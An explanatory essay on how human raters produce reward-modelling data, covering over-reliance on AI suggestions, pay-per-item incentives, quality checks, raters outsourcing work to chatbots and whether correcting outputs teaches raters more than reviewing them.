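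Answering the AI's questions was the method most like a conversation. The experts rated it highest for raising distinctions they hadn't considered, and found it the most tiring. It produced worse instructions than labelling cases, which they found the least tiring.

These results are suggestive at best because the study had only two experts. Both edited first and labelled last, so they had more practice when they used labelling, the most successful method. The methods also covered different parts of the instructions. The experts' edits covered only 12 of the 30 labels, while their labelled cases led to revisions of 24. The study measured how useful the experts' input was to other models, but did not test whether the experts' own judgement improved.

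### When correction turns into approval

Suppose a rater has to correct the pasta answer and an AI assistant suggests "because the air is colder, so pasta cooks more slowly". The suggestion fixes the cooking time but keeps the wrong cause. It reads well, and the rater accepts it. The developer records this as a human correction, although the rater only approved a model's text. In ICAP's terms, the assistant has turned a constructive task into an active one.

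This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. The doctors who sent faulty drafts to patients without editing them did the same. Over-reliance is especially harmful in reward modelling because the same assistant may help every rater, leading them to make the same mistakes. If each rater accepts a wrong suggestion 70 per cent of the time, the majority of five raters will accept it 84 per cent of the time. If a better interface lowers each rater's acceptance rate to 40 per cent, the majority will accept it only 32 per cent of the time. Once most raters reject a wrong suggestion, adding raters again makes the majority more likely to be right.

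*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that an AI's explanations don't appear to reduce people's over-reliance on it, and that some studies suggest they increase it. The paper proposes that people rarely analyse each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to trust the AI. For example, a rater who has seen the assistant answer several cooking questions correctly may stop checking its answers about cooking.

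*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* is more optimistic. It argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and it shows that explanations reduce over-reliance in some situations. If so, over-reliance depends partly on the task. A rater who earns the same for accepting a suggestion as for checking it has little reason to check, particularly if the explanation takes as long to verify as the answer.

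In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, a technique adapted from research on medical decisions. The interface makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. This reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did. But people were less satisfied with these interfaces, and how much they benefited depended on their motivation to think hard. A developer can require paid raters to use an interface they dislike, but an unmotivated rater could enter an arbitrary decision and then copy the assistant's.

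People may also engage more if the assistant leaves some of the work to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this by giving people suggested solutions with no, partial or full explanations. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. For the pasta answer, an assistant could say that the cause given for the lower boiling point needs checking, without offering another. The rater would then have to work out the role of air pressure, much like a student who fills in a missing step. However, spelling and grammar are simpler than physics, and a hint won't help a rater who doesn't know the cause.

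Having raters decide before they consult the assistant also helps reward modelling, because the developer gets a label the assistant has not influenced. As with discussion, the developer can then check a sample to see whether the assistant corrects more answers than it spoils. Token-level correction resembles a dialogue, since the model responds to each change, but it doesn't allow this comparison because the rater sees the model's text from the start.

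## Where classroom evidence does not carry over to paid raters

ICAP's evidence comes almost entirely from students, whose teachers want them to know more at the end of a lesson. A developer wants accurate labels, and a rater wants fair pay for their time. Neither needs the rater to learn anything. A rater may therefore do different work from a student on the same constructive task, and the developer loses the benefit of anything the rater learns if the rater leaves the next day.

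### What pay per item rewards

*Crowd Coach* (2018) notes that pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, typically depends on how many tasks a worker completes. Suppose a developer pays $1 for each corrected pasta answer. A rater can change "faster" to "more slowly" in one minute and submit what looks like a correction. Noticing that the stated cause is also wrong, and replacing it, takes four minutes.

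| | Quick edit | Full repair |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Hourly pay if the developer accepts everything | $60 | $15 |
| Hourly pay if the developer rejects 20% of quick edits | $48 | $15 |
| Hourly pay if the developer rejects 75% of quick edits | $15 | $15 |

Let w be the pay per answer, p the chance that the developer rejects a quick edit and withholds the pay, and t the time each kind of edit takes. The quick edit pays better whenever:

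(1 − p) × w / t_quick > w / t_full

The pay appears on both sides and cancels, so the quick edit pays better unless p is above 1 − t_quick/t_full, which is 75 per cent in this example. Offering $2 instead of $1 doesn't change that. *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which higher pay for small tasks eventually lowered quality because it encouraged people to hurry.

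A penalty larger than the pay for one answer works better. If the developer catches only 5 per cent of quick edits, the rater has to lose a total of $15 for each one caught, which is an hour's pay for careful work. An employee who could lose a job has much more than that at stake, but an anonymous worker who loses $1 can move on to another customer's tasks.

Raters can also save time by clicking carelessly, so the problem isn't unique to correction. But the developer pays more for a correction because it should involve more than selecting. A rater who changes one word on a hunch is paid for constructive work but does only active work. The label then marks an answer that gives the wrong cause as the corrected version.

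Pay per item pushes people to take the quickest route, but how far they give in to that pressure varies. The translation students often chose correcting over marking for the same pay. The study of emissions tables found that extra money does not always help.

### Checking the work and paying for quality

Developers often check raters by mixing test questions with known answers in among the ordinary ones. These work well for facts, such as whether a figure matches a table. But many preference pairs have no known answer, so developers have to test raters with pairs in which one output is obviously better, and a rater who only glances at them will pass.

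For corrections, a developer could plant an error in an output and see whether the rater fixes it. This tests the right skill, but professional translators working without highlights fixed fewer than half of the errors researchers planted, so a missed error is weak evidence that a rater is careless.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse two other checks for raters who choose between two answers. In their model, a rater considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. The company wants to know η but sees only the labels.

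One way to check a rater is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, but two careful people can disagree about a close pair. Suppose each pair has one answer that a careful rater and an expert would each choose 72 per cent of the time. They will agree on 60 per cent of pairs, while a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will agree with the expert on 58 per cent. The expert would have to label about 6,500 pairs to tell these two raters apart with no more than a 5 per cent chance of error either way. Liu and colleagues calculate a more optimistic limit by assuming that the checker knows how the whole population would vote, but three of the four public datasets they examined still required 100 to 500 checks per rater. They point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

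The other check is to show a rater some pairs twice. If a careful rater repeats the same choice 95 per cent of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats it 86 per cent of the time. The company needs about 110 repeated pairs to tell them apart. But people may be much less consistent. In the earlier experiment that repeated comparisons after three days, raters preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. If careful raters are no more consistent than that, the company needs about 1,900 repeated pairs.

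Liu and colleagues then work out how to base pay on such a check. They use a principal-agent model, which economists apply when one party pays another for effort it can't observe. The company sets a payment rule, and the rater chooses η by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company does worse than it would if it could see η directly, but the gap shrinks as the number of checks, n, increases. If the company pays a bonus to raters who score above a threshold, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If pay rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is the fastest rate any payment rule can achieve. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the gap to about 44 per cent of its size with the threshold bonus and to 25 per cent with the steady rule.

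The mathematics depends on careless raters choosing at random, and a bonus for consistency gives them a reason not to. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and hardly has to read. Such a bonus could replace random errors with errors that raters share. The method also works poorly for corrections, because people remember what they wrote, and two good corrections of the same answer can use different words.

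Some labels come from unpaid users. For example, ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. The company also can't insert test questions or repeated pairs into their conversations.

Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer 70 per cent of the time, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability 0.5 + η × (0.7 − 0.5), so someone who chooses it 60 per cent of the time has an estimated η of 0.5. The developer needs many votes from each user to estimate η, because someone who clicks at random 20 times has about a one in four chance of choosing the stronger model's answer at least 12 times. Cai and Li report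 that filtering out less attentive users improved the trained models. But a careful user with unusual tastes also looks inattentive, so the filter may remove some of the preferences the developer wanted to learn about.

Like students, users want to know the answer. Someone about to cook pasta in the mountains, for example, cares whether it will take longer. But users usually ask because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to correct the reply.

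### When a language model does the rater's work

A rater can also paste the pasta answer into a chatbot and return a complete repair within a minute. The repair is better than the quick edit, and the rater still earns $60 an hour. Raters are less tempted to do this when choosing between two short answers, because copying both takes longer than clicking on one. For two long answers, though, a chatbot would save a lot of reading.

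The first estimates of how often this happens are from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT from ones ChatGPT wrote, and applied it to 46 new summaries. It attributed 15 to 21 of them to a language model, depending on how strictly they set it. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies.

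Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, instead gave 250 participants from both platforms a short survey on drones and privacy. They looked for signs such as pasted text and long, detailed answers.

| Platform and date | Task | Estimated share using a language model |
|---|---|---|
| MTurk, June 2023 | Summarise a medical abstract | 33–46% |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summarise a medical abstract | 33–35% |
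| Prolific, summer 2025 | Answer a survey | Under 10% |
| MTurk, summer 2025 | Answer a survey | Over 80% |

The figures don't form a trend, because the tasks and methods changed between 2023 and 2025, and giving an opinion about drones is much easier than summarising a medical paper. The gap between the platforms in 2025 is more informative, since participants on both answered the same survey. All of them had approval ratings above 98 per cent, so earlier customers had rejected less than 2 per cent of their work. That rejection rate is far below the 75 per cent at which quick edits of the pasta answer would stop paying better.

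Researchers often notice the problem but have trouble proving it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they attributed to language models. The most common signs were a style typical of AI and unusually fast work, each of which 64 per cent of the 44 mentioned. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without special treatment.

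Writing style is of little use for detecting corrections that raters outsourced to a chatbot, because a model wrote most of the text anyway. The correction may be only two words long, which is too short for any detector. How the text was entered is better evidence. In the July 2023 study, the classifier flagged 55 per cent of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9 per cent of the others. A correction tool could log pasted words that don't appear in the original output, though it would miss raters who retyped a chatbot's answer and wrongly flag those who pasted from their own notes.

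Attempts to stop workers from using language models succeed only partly. Veselovsky and colleagues reduced estimated use from 28 to 16 per cent by asking workers not to use the models and showing them the abstract as an image. Disabling copy and paste worked about as well, but it removes the best evidence against workers who use a model anyway. Asking workers afterwards is unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who had left clear traces admitted it. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use on Prolific after simply asking people to avoid AI, while on MTurk, disabling copy and paste led to worse data.

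Text that raters outsource to a language model can still be useful. The summaries attributed to language models in July 2023 kept 40 per cent of the essential keywords, against 31 per cent for the others, though they also resembled each other more. Epifano's model-written corrections were useful training data. But a developer who wants a model's corrections can generate them more cheaply without raters. When raters submit them without saying so, the developer pays for human judgement it doesn't get, and if many raters use the same chatbot, its mistakes recur across their work. The raters also skip the thinking that ICAP predicts would help them.

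Paid raters may soon be able to outsource clicking to AI as easily as writing. Xu and Malkin tested agents that can operate a web browser, based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people, so for now, whether raters can outsource clicking depends largely on how developers train the agents.

### What raters know and what they find out

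A teacher normally explains a subject before setting a constructive exercise on it, then marks the result. A rater may get neither explanation nor feedback, so one who replaces "colder air" with another wrong cause may never find out. When Dow and colleagues described crowd work in 2012, most platforms told workers only whether a customer had accepted their work, often days later.

Many raters now work under better conditions. Cai and Li write that the major companies employ full-time teams to label preference data. Outlier, a company that supplies such data, gives its reviewers a training course. In its undated web article *What It Takes to Give a Good Review*, the company warns new reviewers not to treat grading as the same task with a score attached, because this leads to uneven grades. This is advice, not a measurement, but it goes against the idea that practice at correcting answers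 automatically makes people good at judging them.

A developer can teach expert raters its standards, discuss their mistakes with them and keep them for months. In these respects they are more like students than anonymous crowd workers are. Experiments with crowd workers may therefore underestimate how much trained experts would gain from correcting model outputs. But experts also have less left to learn, so the experiments may instead overestimate the gain.

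### Does producing teach more than reviewing?

Dow and colleagues tested whether crowd workers improve with practice. Workers on MTurk wrote reviews of six products they owned, for a flat $1.50. One group received no feedback, a second scored each of its own reviews against a checklist, and a third received scores and comments from an expert. The expert rated every review without knowing which group had written it.

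| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, out of 9 | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating with each further review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Workers who dropped out | 47% | 78% | 61% |

Writing a review is constructive in ICAP's terms, but workers who got no feedback were no better at the end than at the beginning. Those who also ticked boxes on a checklist, which is only active in ICAP's terms, improved significantly. They probably learned from the checklist what a good review contains. A rater who corrects model outputs might also need a list of points to check, such as whether each stated cause is true.

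The dropout rates are a reason for caution. Poor writers may have left when they realised that someone would judge their work, which would raise the average without anyone learning. Dropout less easily explains why those who stayed improved from one review to the next. A separate panel of crowd workers rated the reviews and found no significant difference between the groups. A developer could not use the self-assessments as labels either, because workers rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

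If ICAP's ordering applied to raters, they should learn more from producing answers than from reviewing other people's. *Reviewing versus Doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014) compared the two, and Doroudi and colleagues report that reviewing was the better training, though on subjective tasks such as brainstorming. In their own experiment on web searches, which had definite answers, the two were practically equal. Neither result suggests that raters who only judge outputs learn less than those who write them. However, the checking was more thorough than a typical comparison of outputs, because workers had to answer a series of questions about each solution.

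The evidence that reviewing peers' work can teach more than reading expert solutions is weaker. In Doroudi and colleagues' second experiment, workers who checked one short and one long solution answered 59 per cent of the test questions correctly, the same as those who read expert solutions. Only the 34 workers who happened to check longer solutions did better, scoring 69 per cent, and the researchers singled out this group afterwards. Longer solutions seemed to teach more whether or not the final answer was right, perhaps because they showed more of the steps. In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill found that showing workers one or two randomly chosen peer examples did not significantly improve their later product comparisons.

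Seeing the right answer doesn't guarantee learning. In the 2016 experiment, workers who solved questions and then saw expert solutions improved least of the trained groups. Test questions with feedback work the same way. These workers did best on a question where a common mistake was to stop at a half-finished answer, with 84 per cent correct against 67 per cent for untrained workers. They did worst on a question without that common mistake, with 26 per cent against 43. Doroudi and colleagues compare them to students who look only at what they got wrong in their homework and don't study the full solution. A rater who sees an expert's correction may likewise learn to avoid one error without learning how to find others.

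### When learning repays its cost

Training costs money, and the developer recovers it only if raters stay long enough. In the 2016 experiment, reading two expert solutions cost $0.20 per worker and solving two extra questions cost $2.43. Reading raised accuracy from 48 to 61 per cent, and solving raised it to 54 per cent. If each later question costs $1 and the practice answers are worth nothing to the developer, reading lowers the cost per right answer from the first question onwards, while solving lowers it only after about 20 questions. Nobody in the experiment answered more than five, and the gain from solving was too small to distinguish from chance.

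Fatigue can reduce the benefit of correcting answers. Workers who had already solved two questions spent 6.7 minutes on each test question, compared with 8.3 minutes for untrained workers and 9.6 for those who had read solutions. Practice may have made them faster, or they may have been tired and keen to finish. A lesson lasts about an hour, while a full-time rater works all week, and StepFun's annotators found post-editing more tiring than ranking. A developer who wants raters to learn from correcting could have them correct answers for part of the day and compare answers for the rest.

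Suppose that, under this arrangement, a rater spends three hours correcting practice answers and then gets 75 per cent of comparisons right instead of 70, and that each comparison takes two minutes. By the earlier measure of information, each label then carries 0.189 bits instead of 0.119. The practice replaced 90 comparisons, worth 10.7 bits, so the rater has to make about 150 further comparisons, which takes five hours, to make up for it. If half of the raters leave straight after training, each of the others has to make about 300 to make up for the whole group's practice. If accuracy rises by only one percentage point, a rater who stays needs about 850 comparisons, or 28 hours, to make up for their own.

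A full-time rater's later work could make up for any of these costs within a few weeks, but a crowd worker who labels 20 items and leaves won't do enough work to make up for them. The net cost of practice is lower if the developer can also train on the corrections.

### Where the transfer is most plausible

Evidence from students is most likely to apply where a developer recreates the main features of a class. For example, a company might hire nurses for six months to correct a model's answers about medication. The questions have right answers, and the nurses know enough to work out most of them but don't spot every error immediately. The company pays by the hour and shows the nurses each week which of their corrections a pharmacist rejected and why. It also reads a sample of the corrections to check whether they contain reasoning or only small changes of wording. The nurses then have a reason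 to do the constructive work, and they stay long enough for the company to benefit if that work improves their judgement.

Each departure from this arrangement weakens the case. If the company paid per answer, the nurses would earn more by making the smallest edit that passes. If it never told them which corrections were wrong, they could repeat the same mistake for months. If it asked them which of two correct answers sounded kinder, they could think more carefully about tone without their choices coming any closer to what patients prefer.
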